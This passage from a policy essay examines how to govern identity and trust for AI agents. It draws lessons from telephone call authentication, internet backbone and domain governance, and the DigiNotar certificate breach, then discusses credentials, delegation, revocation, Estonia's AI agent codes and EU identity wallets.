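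A similar rule for agents would let the owner of a payment system refuse an agent for failing a safety test but not for coming from a competitor. The test would be much harder to write than the one for telephones, because engineers could measure whether a telephone put too high a voltage on the line, but whether an agent does harm depends on what it is asked to do and whom it interacts with.

In 1974, the US government sued to break up AT&T. Under the settlement, AT&T gave up its local telephone businesses on 1 January 1984. These became seven regional companies, which had to offer every long-distance carrier connections of equal quality. The aim was to separate local lines, where competition was difficult, from long-distance service, where it was possible.

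In Britain, a court ruled in 1880 that telephone calls fell within the state-run Post Office's telegraph monopoly. The Post Office then licensed private companies, and in 1912 it took over nearly all of the remaining private network. It both owned and operated the network, and Treasury borrowing limits restricted what it could build. Customers sometimes waited months for a line. The government split British Telecom from the Post Office in 1981, licensed a competitor, Mercury, and in 1984 sold just over half of British Telecom to investors. A new regulator, Oftel, enforced a limit on British Telecom's price increases.

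The British sale left the company whole, including the lines into homes that its competitors needed. British Telecom did not set up a separate division, Openreach, to supply those lines on equal terms until 2006. The two histories suggest that changing the owner does little for neutrality if one company still controls something its competitors need. Agent infrastructure may have fewer such bottlenecks, because a protocol does not need a cable to each house, but a registry that every supplier checks could become one.

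### The duty to carry everyone

Common carriage is a duty placed on businesses that carry goods or messages for the public. They must serve anyone who makes a reasonable request, on reasonable terms and without unjust discrimination. English courts developed the duty for carriers such as ferries and wagons. Congress extended it to telephone companies in 1910 and restated it in the Communications Act of 1934. The duty applies regardless of who owns the carrier, and it allows different prices where costs differ. It would be a way to require neutrality in agent infrastructure without public ownership. For example, a registry could charge for a costly check but could not charge more because a rival had developed the agent.

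A carrier's duty to serve everyone is hard to apply when some customers intend harm. Telephone companies have traditionally carried calls without judging them, and the FCC for years discouraged them from blocking calls. In 2017 it expressly allowed them to block certain calls that were almost certainly fraudulent, such as those that appeared to come from unassigned numbers. A provider of agent infrastructure would face this problem from the start, because it would need to exclude dangerous agents without using safety as an excuse to exclude competitors. Websites raise a separate question, since most have never had a carrier's duty to admit visitors.

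### How a telephone company vouches for a caller

Caller ID was easy to fake because telephone networks passed on whatever number the caller's equipment supplied. STIR/SHAKEN is a set of standards that lets the company where a call starts vouch for the number. It is the closest working parallel to agent identity, because a company that knows the caller makes a signed statement to another company that does not. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026) describes the process:

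1. The caller's company considers what it knows about the customer and whether the customer may use the number.
2. It chooses an "attestation", a grade of A, B or C that states how much it can vouch for.
3. It puts the number, the grade and its own name into a small digital token and signs it. The token travels with the call, together with the location of the public key needed to check it.
4. Any companies in between pass the token along.
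5. The recipient's company checks the signature and can use the result when it decides whether to label or block the call.

The signature proves which company vouched for the call and that nobody altered the statement on the way, but not that the company told the truth. *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (TransNexus, 2026) provides evidence on how informative the grades are, using calls received by customers of TransNexus, which sells authentication software.

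| Grade | What the caller's company asserts | Share of calls with this grade that were robocalls |
|---|---|---|
| A | It knows the customer, who may use this number | 1.6% |
| B | It knows the customer but has not confirmed the right to the number | 3.8% |
| C | It cannot vouch for the caller, for example because the call came from abroad | 7.8% |

Robocalls made up 3.2% of all calls, so a call with an A was half as likely as average to be a robocall. But A was by far the most common grade. Multiplying each grade's robocall rate by its share of calls suggests that about 39% of the graded robocalls carried an A. An A is therefore mildly reassuring to a recipient, but blocking all calls without one would still let many robocalls through.

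### Who controls the signatures

A company needs a digital certificate to sign calls, and the industry controls who gets one. The Secure Telephone Identity Governance Authority (STI-GA), an industry body set up in 2018, makes the policies. It selects an administrator, currently iconectiv, which approves telephone companies and the 11 firms that issue certificates. Telephone companies pay for the system through annual fees, which for 2026 range from $450 to $97,500 depending on the size of the company (STI-GA, 2026).

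The standards began as voluntary work. A group at the Internet Engineering Task Force wrote the protocols, and two industry organisations adapted them for telephone companies. In 2019 Congress passed the TRACED Act, which called for "the speedy implementation" of the technology (Trusty, 2026, *Statement of Commissioner Olivia Trusty*). The FCC ordered companies to follow three of the industry's own documents and gave the largest ones until June 2021. Government thus made an industry standard compulsory without designing it. At first the FCC also saw no need to help govern the certificates.

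Participation increased because the FCC required every company to sign with its own certificate. STI-GA recorded more than 550 new participants in 2025, after the requirement, compared with slightly more than 100 the year before. Coverage is still incomplete. TransNexus found that 54.8% of calls arrived with a signature in August 2026, the highest share it had recorded. TNS (2025), a telecommunications services company, reported that the share was already 84% between the largest carriers in early 2025. The gap exists partly because the system works only on internet-based networks, and smaller carriers still have older equipment.

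### What happened to robocalls

The number of robocalls in the United States has changed little. Telecompetitor's *Robocall volume shows little sign of decreasing* cites estimates by YouMail, a call-blocking company, of about 50 to 55 billion a year over the five years to 2025. YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Over 4.25 Billion Robocalls in June* (2026) reports a slightly lower total of 48.7 billion for the previous twelve months, the lowest for any such period since November 2022. But July had the highest monthly total in a year, and 49% of those calls were telemarketing or suspected scams (ConsumerAffairs, 2026).

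These totals are an imperfect test of STIR/SHAKEN, since they include lawful calls such as appointment reminders, and a caller can make an illegal robocall without faking the number. Nobody knows how high the totals would have been without the system. Misused signatures are more direct evidence of a weakness. The FCC found that Lingo Telecom gave an A to 3,978 calls that used a faked number and an AI imitation of President Biden's voice. The American Bankers Association examined 12,900 calls that illegally used the numbers of 47 large businesses, and more than half had an A or a B.

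Telephone companies earn money from the calls they sign, so strict checks can cost them business. TRUSTe's certificates for websites had a similar problem. The Governance Authority could discourage false grades by withdrawing a company's permission to sign, but it has seldom done so. In 2025 the administrator withdrew permission from 99 companies for not paying their fees and from another 99 for not supplying the data used to calculate those fees. According to the FCC, the authority had never permanently removed a company on its own initiative for any other reason.

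STI-GA has a case for caution. In December 2024 the FCC ordered the removal of more than 2,000 companies' entries from a database that must list every participant in call signing. STI-GA says only 52 of the companies looked like participants, and that some had a second valid entry or quickly filed a new one. By the end of 2025, seven had lost permission to sign calls. STI-GA also argues that signatures help trace illegal calls faster, even if they do not stop them.

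In May 2026 the FCC proposed to supervise the authority much more closely. The authority would have to vet companies before approving them, seek out evidence of misuse and report on its enforcement every quarter. The FCC had left open the possibility of intervening since before the authority existed, but it waited about six years after making the standard compulsory to propose this. For agent credentials, a legislature could avoid that delay by setting the conditions for removal in the same law that makes the credentials mandatory.

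The industry's system also depends on public records. During the 2025 federal government shutdown, the administrator could not check the FCC's databases and had to stop approving new companies. A private agent registry that relied on official records could have the same problem.

Agent identity would be harder in several ways. Telephone numbers come from a managed public supply, and in April 2026 the FCC's database listed only 10,872 voice providers. Anyone with a computer can run an agent, and no comparable list of operators exists. A call's signature only has to show that the caller may use the number, whereas a supplier dealing with the bakery's agent needs to know whether the agent may spend 300 euros. The American system is also national, and at the end of 2025 its administrators were still preparing to automate checks on US calls to Canada, while agents already visit websites in many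 countries.

The largest difference is that an ordinary telephone call starts with a telephone company that serves the caller, though older equipment prevents some of these companies from signing calls. An agent built on a downloaded model may have no such company behind it. Its operator could sign for it, but the supplier would then need a reason to trust the operator.

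## How the internet's names and security certificates came to be governed

Anyone can set up a website, just as anyone can run an agent, so web users have long had to deal with strangers whom no telephone company vouches for. Several arrangements developed for running the internet. The US government paid for the main American network until 1995. A Californian non-profit now coordinates the internet's names, while the makers of web browsers decide which organisations to trust to confirm a website's identity.

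### A public backbone closed to ordinary business

A backbone is a long-distance network that connects smaller networks. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds research for the US government, started one called NSFNET in the mid-1980s to link supercomputer centres. In 1987 it chose Merit, a consortium of Michigan universities, to rebuild and manage the network. IBM supplied the computers and MCI, a telephone company, supplied the lines. Frazer writes in *NSFNET*, the project's final report, that both companies contributed far more than their agreements required, partly because they wanted experience in a new business.

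The NSF allowed only traffic that supported research and education. That became awkward as the internet grew from 217 connected networks in July 1988 to more than 50,000 in April 1995. The regional networks that linked campuses to the backbone wanted commercial customers too, and a manager at Merit wondered whether Michigan would need a second network just to connect Ford. According to the Internet Society's *Happy Birthday, Backbone*, commercial carriers set up their own exchange in 1991 for traffic the NSF would not carry.

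Merit, IBM and MCI had meanwhile created a non-profit company, ANS, to run the backbone as Merit's subcontractor. In 1991 ANS formed a subsidiary to sell service to businesses. New internet companies complained that the NSF was competing with them unfairly, and universities worried about the price and quality of their connections. The same conflict could arise if a government paid a company that sells agents to run an agent registry.

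The NSF decided to replace its public backbone with commercial ones. It published a draft plan in 1992, received more than 240 pages of comments, and invited bids in 1993. The commercial backbones would meet at four privately run exchange points. For four years, the NSF would pay the regional networks a shrinking subsidy to buy service from commercial carriers. Those carriers had to connect at the exchange points, so the subsidy paid for interoperability as well as access.

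Harris and Gerich (1996) report in *Retiring the NSFNET Backbone Service* that no regional network met the deadline of 31 October 1994 for moving its traffic off the backbone. By mid-April 1995, only seven had cut all ties to it. Merit then announced that it would disconnect everyone on 21 April, nine days before the final shutdown, to find any places that would become unreachable. Several networks replied that they would lose internet access completely, so Merit made separate arrangements for them. NSFNET closed on schedule on 30 April.

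While the NSF paid for the backbone, it could exclude commercial traffic from it, but it could not stop companies from connecting elsewhere. After 1995 no single body could keep traffic off the American internet as a whole. The NSF could leave because other suppliers existed by then and it had set a closing date and paid for the move. A government that funds an agent registry could plan its exit the same way, although doing so would be harder if only one supplier could take over.

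### Standards that nobody has to follow

The separate networks could work together because they used the same protocols, many of which came from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). One was the Border Gateway Protocol, whose weakness led to the YouTube outage of 2008. Frazer recounts that two engineers from Cisco and IBM sketched it on a napkin outside an IETF meeting. NSFNET was the first network to use it. Merit's staff found that their routing tables, which list where to send traffic, were doubling in size every ten months. They helped persuade the IETF to adopt a more compact way of grouping addresses.

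Anyone can take part in the IETF, and its working groups decide by "rough consensus" instead of formal votes. The members of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) are organisations that pay fees. Neither body can force anyone to use a standard, so the companies that would have to build it into their products hold much of the power to block it. In 2019 the W3C agreed to leave the standard for HTML, the language of web pages, to a group that Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla control. Those companies make the main browsers, so a version of HTML they rejected would have had little effect.

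Chan expects many agent standards to extend existing ones. For example, a protocol that lets a person give one web service limited access to another could also let the bakery give its agent limited permissions. This is a good reason to use the existing standards bodies. But companies won't necessarily adopt what a working group agrees on, and those with the most users will have the most influence over which standards succeed.

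### One list of names

The domain name system translates names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. It is a hierarchy of lists. At the top, the root zone file lists every ending, such as .org or .com, and shows where to find the registry for each. The .org registry lists the names that end in .org and can't change any others. There has to be a single root, because if two roots conflicted, the same name could lead to different websites.

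In 1998 the US government handed management of the domain name system to the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a new non-profit in California. ICANN's board makes policy with advice from registries, internet companies, governments, non-commercial users and others. The government kept a contract with ICANN through the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department. Under this arrangement, ICANN decided on each change to the root zone file, NTIA checked that ICANN had followed its own procedures, and the company Verisign edited the file.

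NTIA's *Q and A on IANA Stewardship Transition* (2016) describes the government's role as "largely clerical". The Congressional Research Service's *The Future of Internet Governance* (September 2016) confirms that NTIA had never refused a change, but adds that many in the internet community saw the contract as a "backstop" in case ICANN became insolvent or fell under the control of one group.

Other governments resented the United States' special position, and some wanted a United Nations agency to take over. In March 2014 NTIA offered to give up its role, provided no government or intergovernmental body replaced it. Some members of Congress feared hostile governments would gain influence anyway. Congress banned NTIA from spending money on the handover in fiscal years 2015 and 2016. The second ban ran out on 30 September 2016, and the contract expired the next day.

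NTIA reports that Verisign now maintains the root under a contract with ICANN. ICANN's participants gained new powers to replace the government's check. Acting together, they can reject ICANN's budget, remove individual directors or the whole board, and start a binding independent review. Governments still only advise, but the board needs a 60% vote to reject advice that no government objected to.

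Before 2016, one government could in theory block any change to the root, but since then blocking ICANN's board has required several groups to agree. That protects ICANN from a single government, but a coalition is slower to act in an emergency. NTIA expected the participants not to need their new powers for several years and hoped they would never use them, so the handover started with safeguards that nobody had tested.

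### The attempt to sell .org

The first major dispute after the handover was over the planned sale of Public Interest Registry, the non-profit that has run .org since 2003. In November 2019 its parent, the Internet Society, also a non-profit, announced that it would sell the registry to Ethos Capital, a new private equity firm, for $1.135 billion, according to Digital Watch's *The .org controversy*. The registry would become a for-profit company.

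Under its contract, Public Interest Registry needed ICANN's approval for a change of control, and ICANN could not unreasonably withhold it. ICANN refused on 30 April 2020, and its *Approved Board Resolutions* (2020) give the reasons. The registry would have taken on $360 million of debt, nearly four times its annual revenue, for the benefit of the buyer and seller. Ethos had never run a registry, and Public Interest Registry declined to tell ICANN exactly how much each investor would own.

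The buyer had offered to limit price increases until June 2027 and to create a council that could veto changes to policies on free expression and users' data. ICANN objected that the registry's own board would approve the council's members. It also did not want to have to enforce promises that were largely unnecessary while the registry remained a non-profit.

California's attorney general, who supervises the state's non-profits, had written to ICANN two weeks earlier telling it to reject the sale, and threatened "whatever action necessary" to protect the non-profit community. ICANN said the letter was only one of its reasons. Nobody can know whether it would have refused without that pressure, but a state official clearly still had real influence over ICANN more than three years after the federal contract ended.

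People with .org addresses could protest, but they had no vote. The Internet Society complained that ICANN had "acted as a regulatory body it was never meant to be". The complaint had some merit, since ICANN was using a contract to judge the public interest. But ICANN could not have refused a new owner for a registry of more than 10.5 million names without the clause in that contract. The registry's non-profit status had not stopped its parent from trying to sell it. For an agent registry, it would be sensible to require outside approval for a sale and to list the grounds for refusal in advance.

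### How a browser checks a website

The domain name system finds a website's address, but an attacker on the network can redirect a visitor to an imitation. A certificate lets the visitor's browser detect this. It works as follows:

1. The website's operator creates a pair of linked keys. It keeps the private key secret and can show the public key to anyone.
2. The operator applies to a certificate authority, an organisation that vouches for websites. The authority checks that the applicant controls the website's name, for instance by asking it to place a particular file on the site.
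3. The authority signs a statement that this public key belongs to this name until a certain date. The signed statement is the certificate.
4. When somebody visits, the website sends its certificate. The browser checks the name, the date and the authority's signature.
5. The website proves that it holds the matching private key, and the two sides set up an encrypted connection.

The browser can check the signature because it has a list of authorities it trusts, either its own or the operating system's. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla keep the main lists. To get on a list, an authority has to pass audits and follow the rules of the organization that keeps it.

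In the basic design, the browser checks only that some authority on its list signed the certificate, not that the website's owner chose that authority. A small Dutch company could therefore vouch for Google, even if Google had never dealt with it. The .org registry can't alter a .com name, but the certificate system had no such boundaries, so every website was only as safe as the weakest authority on the list.

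### The failure of DigiNotar

In 2011 an attacker broke into DigiNotar, a company that sold security certificates to businesses and the Dutch government. DigiNotar hired the security company Fox-IT to investigate, and Fox-IT's chief executive published the initial findings on 5 September (Prins, 2011, in *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach*).

The attacker was active in DigiNotar's systems by 17 June and created a false certificate for Google's sites on 10 July. DigiNotar noticed some false certificates in a routine check on 19 July and had revoked 332 of them by 27 July. It missed the Google certificate, which somebody used on a large scale from 4 August to impersonate Google in Iran. In late August an Iranian user posted in a Google forum about a warning from the Chrome browser, which had a built-in list of the authorities that could vouch for Google's sites. DigiNotar revoked the certificate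 on 29 August.

Prins counted 531 false certificates, of which 344 named a website or group of websites, including those of Facebook, Twitter, Skype and the CIA. About 300,000 internet addresses had received the false Google certificate, more than 99% of them in Iran. The number of people affected is uncertain, since several people can share an address and one person can use several addresses. The attacker could have read these people's email and copied the login cookies that gave access to their accounts.

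DigiNotar kept its certificate servers in a physically secure room but left them accessible over its office network, where a single weak password gave access to all of them. The investigators found no antivirus software on the servers they examined, and DigiNotar had not updated the software on its public website. These weaknesses existed even though another security firm regularly tested and audited the company.

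DigiNotar's revocation system had a further weakness. When a browser checked whether a certificate was still valid, the system returned "good" unless DigiNotar had revoked it, even if DigiNotar had no record of issuing it. The technical standard allowed this. The false Google certificate was missing from DigiNotar's records, so browsers that checked it received "good". On 1 September DigiNotar began returning "revoked" for every certificate it did not recognise. An agent registry should treat unrecognised credentials the same way from the start.

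Microsoft, Google and Mozilla soon stopped trusting all of DigiNotar's certificates, according to *DigiNotar (2011)*, from NATO's cyber defence research centre (CCDCOE). Because the attacker had deleted logs, nobody could be sure that the 531 were the only false ones. IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands* recounts that the decision ended DigiNotar's certificate business and disrupted Dutch government services online. Prins had found no proof of false certificates in the government's part of the system, but the attacker had reached those servers too. The browser makers' decision also penalised public offices that had chosen DigiNotar but were not otherwise at fault.

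### Distrust, public logs and free certificates

The browser makers dropped DigiNotar without an order from any regulator. They could act quickly because they controlled the lists of trusted authorities and could send every user an update. They later used this power more gradually. When Google lost confidence in Symantec, one of the largest authorities, it announced a timetable in 2017 and removed trust in stages during 2018, which gave websites time to find a replacement.

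Browsers can punish an authority by distrusting it, but only after somebody has discovered a false certificate. To make discovery easier, Google's engineers proposed certificate logs, which are public lists that anyone can search. Before issuing a certificate, an authority submits it to a log and receives a signed receipt. Chrome has required proof of logging for new certificates since 2018. The logs are designed so that outsiders can detect any attempt to remove or alter an entry. Website owners can watch the logs for certificates they did not request. If this system had existed in 2011, Google could probably have found the false certificate within about a day, instead of waiting for a complaint from Iran.

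Logs don't prevent an authority from issuing a false certificate, and they help only if somebody monitors them. Logging agent credentials would also raise a privacy problem, because the log could show competitors which businesses use agents and what for, whereas website names are usually public already. The log could contain only bare identifiers, but each principal would then need to know which ones to monitor.

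The third repair addressed websites that had no certificate, often because certificates cost money and took effort to install and renew. Let's Encrypt, a certificate authority run by the non-profit Internet Security Research Group (2025), began issuing free certificates automatically in September 2015. Its first sponsors were Mozilla, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Cisco, Akamai and IdenTrust. Browsers did not yet trust Let's Encrypt, and it could hardly have started if IdenTrust, an established authority, had not vouched for it.

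Let's Encrypt issued its millionth certificate in March 2016, and by late 2025 it was sometimes issuing ten million a day. According to *A Note from our Executive Director* (Aas, 2025), it is now the largest certificate authority by number of certificates and serves more than 700 million websites. It relies on donations and sponsors, and the Internet Security Research Group worries that people may stop supporting a service they never have to think about. Its size is also a risk, since a long failure would affect much of the web.

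Encryption spread quickly in these years. Among Firefox users, the share of connections that were encrypted rose from below 30% to around 80% worldwide in about five years, and has stayed there. In the United States it is close to 95%. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share in Chrome rose from 30–45% in 2015 to 95–99% around 2020. The two browsers have different users, which may explain part of the gap, but in both the share rose greatly and then levelled off.

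Aas acknowledges that Let's Encrypt can't take all the credit. Browser makers were also pushing website owners to encrypt by marking unencrypted sites as "Not secure". In October 2025 Chrome's team announced that, a year later, the browser would begin asking users for permission before their first visit to each unencrypted public site. In a trial, the typical user saw fewer than one such warning a week. These warnings give website owners a strong reason to encrypt their sites, even though no law requires it.

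A fraudster can get a certificate for a lookalike web address, because the authority that issues it usually checks only who controls the name. Wider use of encryption therefore doesn't mean that more websites are trustworthy. The bakery's supplier needs to know much more about an agent than who controls a name.

### Who would do the browser makers' job for agents?

Browser makers came to regulate certificates in practice because nearly every visitor reaches the web through one of a few browsers. Agents have no obvious equivalent. If each supplier decided for itself which issuers of agent credentials to trust, nobody could remove a careless issuer everywhere at once. If suppliers left the decision to a few payment companies or to gatekeepers such as Cloudflare, those companies could act quickly but would also gain the power to exclude an issuer from most of the market.

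Whether an overseer removes a bad issuer depends on its incentives as much as its power. Telephone companies earn money from the calls they sign, and their industry body has rarely removed one for bad signatures. Browser makers had less to lose by removing DigiNotar, and their own users were in danger. But browser makers are not entirely neutral. Google now runs a certificate authority as well as the most widely used browser, so it helps set the rules for its competitors. A company that vouched for its own agents and decided which other issuers to trust would have a similar conflict of interest. It should at least have to publish its reasons for removing an issuer, and an independent body should hear appeals.

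Limiting what each issuer can vouch for would also help. An issuer that checks Dutch companies could be allowed to sign credentials only for them, much as the .org registry controls only .org names. A break-in would then do less damage, and adding another issuer would not put every principal at risk.

The history of certificates supports Chan's view that private bodies improve security after a serious failure, but the improvement was slow. Chrome did not require logging for all new certificates until seven years after the DigiNotar attack, and the change did not help the people in Iran whose email had been exposed. Designers of agent credentials can already copy the logs and the rules for removing a bad issuer, without waiting for a similar attack.

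## Identity: who vouches for an agent

A web certificate only has to link a public key to a website's name. An agent's credential has to do more, because a supplier that gets an order from the bakery's agent may need to know which agent it is, whom it acts for and what it may do. The evidence has to come from different sources, because the developer knows which model the agent runs on, an official business register shows that the bakery exists, and only the bakery knows what it has authorised. These facts also change at different speeds, since the developer may update the model overnight while the bakery may keep its legal identity for decades.

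"Which agent" can mean the trained model, the agent that someone has configured from it with instructions and tools, or the copy running on a particular computer (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026, *AI Identity*). A supplier that cares about safety tests needs to identify the model, while an investigator tracing one fraudulent order needs to identify the running copy.

Many organisations don't yet separate their agents. Otsuka and colleagues cite industry figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys, which are passwords for software. If five agents share a key, the logs attribute all their actions to one user, and the organisation can't block one agent without blocking the other four.

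### From issue to revocation

The bakery's agent could obtain and use a credential as follows:

1. The agent's software creates a pair of linked keys and keeps the private one secret.
2. The bakery's owner proves their own identity to an issuer, along with their right to act for the bakery.
3. The owner sets a mandate, such as packaging orders of up to 500 euros each until 31 December.
4. The issuer signs a statement that links the agent's public key to the bakery and the mandate. This statement is the credential.
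5. The agent sends the credential to a supplier with its order, and signs the order with its private key.
6. The supplier checks both signatures, the expiry date and the mandate, and finds out whether the issuer has revoked the credential.

The agent's own signature guards against credential theft. Many online services use bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. In the design above, a thief who copies the credential still can't sign orders without the agent's private key. The signature also covers the details and time of the order, so nobody can reuse it for a different order.

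Revocation is harder, because the supplier has to learn that a credential is no longer valid. It could ask the issuer about every order, which gives an up-to-date answer but shows the issuer who is trading with whom. It could download a list of revoked credentials every few hours, which reveals less but may be out of date. Or the issuer could make each credential last only an hour and refuse to renew it once the bakery cancels. If the bakery cancels at a random moment, the old credential keeps working for half an hour on average. A shorter lifetime reduces the delay, but then even a brief failure at the issuer would stop the agent from trading.

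Even a perfect identity check gives little evidence of what the agent will do next. Otsuka and colleagues point out that current methods authenticate something like a certificate or a running program, not the intentions behind the next action. An attacker could hijack the bakery's agent a second after it had proved its identity, so the supplier still has to compare each order with the mandate.

### Handing authority to a second agent

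Suppose the bakery's agent uses another company's agent to book deliveries. The bakery's agent can sign a new statement that lets the booking agent spend up to 80 euros on deliveries this week. The booking agent shows a haulier this statement and the original credential, and the haulier follows the signatures back to the bakery. If the bakery's agent shared its private key instead, the haulier could not tell the two agents apart, and the booking agent could also buy boxes.

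Each handover should narrow the authority, a rule known as scope attenuation, so the bakery's original mandate would have to cover deliveries as well as packaging. Revocation has to follow the same chain. If the bakery cancels its own agent's credential, the booking agent's authority should end too, so the haulier must check every link in the chain.

Helpers can together overspend a shared budget even if each has a lower limit than the agent that appointed it. Suppose the bakery lets its agent spend 1,000 euros a month, and the agent authorises three helpers to spend 600 euros each. Together they could spend 1,800 euros. To prevent this, somebody has to subtract each grant from what remains of the budget, or count all the spending in one place.

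Otsuka and colleagues found no production-ready standard that lets every service along a chain of agents trace authority back to the person who first gave it. Services also lack a common vocabulary for permissions. If one company's "purchasing" includes refunds and another's does not, software can't reliably check whether a handover has narrowed the authority. Until that changes, a cautious haulier might reasonably ask the bakery to approve the booking directly.

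### Copies, forks and mergers

Identity schemes for people rely on each person having one body, which lasts a lifetime and can't be in two places at once. An official can compare a face with a passport, and can detect fraud when two people present the same passport. When someone copies an agent together with its private key, both copies can use the same credential, and a supplier can't tell which is the original. Hadfield and colleagues want identifiers that work whether an agent exists for 20 milliseconds or 20 years, and that can record how agents have been split, copied and combined.

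One defence against copying is to give each running copy its own short-lived certificate. SPIRE, an open-source program that issues such certificates, first checks the copy's machine, account and software package. According to Otsuka and colleagues, the payments company Block already uses such a system. This approach works well inside one company, whose staff control the machines, but an outside supplier would have to trust that company's checks.

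Forking an agent creates two versions that can develop differently, so a safety certificate earned by the original should not automatically cover both. Otsuka and colleagues describe a design that stores a digital fingerprint of the model in its identity record, so any change to the model invalidates the identity. But the fingerprint cannot distinguish between exact copies, or detect a hijacker who changes an agent's behaviour without altering the model.

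When two agents merge, it is unclear which permissions the new agent should have. Suppose the bakery's agent may buy only packaging, a neighbouring café's agent may buy only coffee, and the two businesses combine them. If the new agent inherits both mandates, an attacker who hijacks it through one business's supplier can spend the other's money. If it keeps only what both businesses authorised, it can buy nothing. The safest rule is probably to treat the merged agent as new and ask each business for a fresh mandate.

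### Estonia's agent codes

A state could avoid most of these problems by identifying the principal's machines as a group rather than each agent. Estonia's plan has moved in this direction. *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (Government of Estonia, 2026) announced "AI ID codes" on 17 June. A person or company would be able to let an agent only view data, for example, or only prepare a payment, instead of giving it access to everything.

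Estonia already has much of what this requires. Every resident has an eleven-digit personal code, which banks, pharmacies and state registers all use. Ilves (2026), a former chief information officer of the Estonian government, stresses in the personal account *Built for Delegation* that the code is not secret. People prove who they are with an ID card or a phone app. They also delegate to one another constantly. For example, an accountant files a company's taxes under the accountant's own identity, with rights the company has granted. The tax and customs system alone offers more than 191 separate permissions. But an agent has no code of its own to receive such rights, so it has to act as if it were its owner.

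Ilves described the design under discussion in August. A person would receive a second code, probably beginning with 9, in a separate register. The code would belong to a kind of digital twin of the person, and any number of agents could act through it. Services would learn that a machine was acting and on whose behalf. But if one of several agents sharing a code misbehaved, the code alone would not show which one.

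According to Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026), the government first intended to let people and companies register several agents each, but by October the revised draft allowed only individuals to register, with one agent each. Cybernetica, a company that helped to design Estonia's digital government, sent 11 pages of criticism and advised ministries not to approve the draft. No ministry approved it by the deadline, although the State Chancellery did.

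Cybernetica's Arne Ansper objected that registration would not make an agent secure. The agent would also need to authenticate itself and sign as securely as a person does with an ID card. Ilves's description of the existing personal code as "an address, not a lock" supports this objection. An attacker could use a weakly protected agent with broad authority to get around the strong protection on its owner's card.

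The cabinet nevertheless approved a bill on 12 November (Teige, *Estonia's Code for AI*, 2026). Supporters called the plan bold and critics called it a publicity stunt, according to *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику* (2026) in the Russian-language business newspaper Деловые ведомости. Parliament must approve the bill before anyone can register a code.

A code is useful only if public services can interpret it. The Estonian Information System Authority's *Reason Reserve / Aruait* describes a separate project on how services should check an agent's authority. The project treats access to information, actions and signatures as separate permissions, so an agent that may read a permit file would still need permission to submit an application. It also requires that people can withdraw permissions. The project has a budget of 1 million euros. It runs until April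 2028, so Estonia may have codes well before its services can fully check what an agent may do.

### European wallets and the case for an EU system

An Estonian code would mean little to a supplier in Portugal. The European Union has a wider scheme. Its eIDAS 2.0 regulation requires every member state to offer a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. The state can provide the wallet itself, commission someone to do so or recognise a private one. A wallet holds signed statements from official and private bodies, and its owner can reveal one fact, such as being over 18, without revealing the rest.

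The wallets are designed for human users. As the earlier grocery example showed, a wallet that asks for a face scan at each purchase gives the user no way to grant an agent standing permission. *AI agents cannot be governed without their own digital identity* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, argues that this fault is general in EU law, where the rules on identity, platforms and AI are all written as if only people and legally constituted organisations act online. Nobody can enforce rules on what agents may do without a way to attribute an action to an agent and its principal. CEPS therefore wants the EU to build an identity system for agents, with secure protocols for their dealings with people and one another.

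The case for attribution is strong, but attribution may not require an official identity for each agent. The bakery's owner could sign a mandate once with a wallet, and the agent could carry it until the mandate expired. Any supplier in the EU could check the signature without a central list of agents. The wallet would have to support this, but Otsuka and colleagues think its cryptography could be extended to authorise agents. A business wallet, which the European Commission proposed in November 2025, would suit the bakery better than a personal one.

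Governments have the same problem with their own AI agents. In August 2026 the chief information officer of the US intelligence community said the government had no unified system for identifying AI agents across agencies, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

### Developers that vouch for their own agents

A developer can give its agents identities without anyone's permission. Google's protocol for communication between agents uses an Agent Card, a file at a standard web address that lists the agent's name, skills and how to connect to it. The publisher can sign the card, which proves that nobody has altered it and that it comes from the holder of a particular key. A supplier that has dealt with that publisher before can therefore recognise it.

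The publisher also writes everything on the card. As Otsuka and colleagues note, no third party confirms which model the agent uses or how it behaves, so a dishonest operator can claim whatever it likes. A card from a well-known developer is more useful, because that developer has a reputation to lose and knows its models firsthand. The developer can also cut off a faulty version within minutes.

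Developers know less about their customers. An email address and a working payment card don't prove that the bakery exists or that the account holder may act for it. A developer would also lose business if it checked too strictly, and the same incentive led telephone companies to give good grades to bad calls. Self-issued identity therefore works best for establishing which agent this is. The card networks' own registers of agents have a similar limit. Birch notes that they don't provide portable, legally recognised proof of the principal.

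### The OpenID Foundation's standards

The OpenID Foundation is a non-profit standards body best known for OpenID Connect, which lets people sign in to one website with an account from another. The Foundation leaves vouching for agents to companies and writes rules for them, so that a service can understand statements from many issuers.

Its work on agents starts with a common bad practice, in which an agent reuses the token its user received at login and the service treats the agent's actions as the user's. Under an "on-behalf-of" scheme, the agent instead presents its own credential and the user's token to the server that grants access. The server issues a new token that names the user in one field and the agent in another. If the bakery's agent cancels an order by mistake, the supplier's log will show that the agent did it on the bakery's behalf.

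Another standard lets a user approve an action after leaving the website. The agent sends a request to the user's identity provider, which sends a prompt to the user's phone and issues a token if the user agrees. Otsuka and colleagues doubt that this can keep up with autonomous agents. At 15 seconds each, 200 approvals a day would take 50 minutes, and few people would read the later ones carefully. The method makes more sense for rare decisions, such as an order above the bakery's usual limit.

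Neither standard solves the problem of long chains of agents. A standards body also can't force careless issuers to follow the rules, as the history of web certificates showed, so someone else would still have to decide whose tokens to trust.

### A registry of pseudonyms

Under the licence-plate design that Hadfield and colleagues describe, third-party registries would issue each agent a pseudonymous identifier. The profile behind that identifier would include the principal, the agent's authority and an "agent bill of materials", which lists the underlying models, the tests they have undergone and the company that provides the agent.

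The amount of checking would depend on the risk. People can buy lunch with cash but need ID to open a bank account, and Hadfield and colleagues suggest similar tiers for agents. An agent might need to show more identification before opening an account, renting AI chips or synthesising biological materials.

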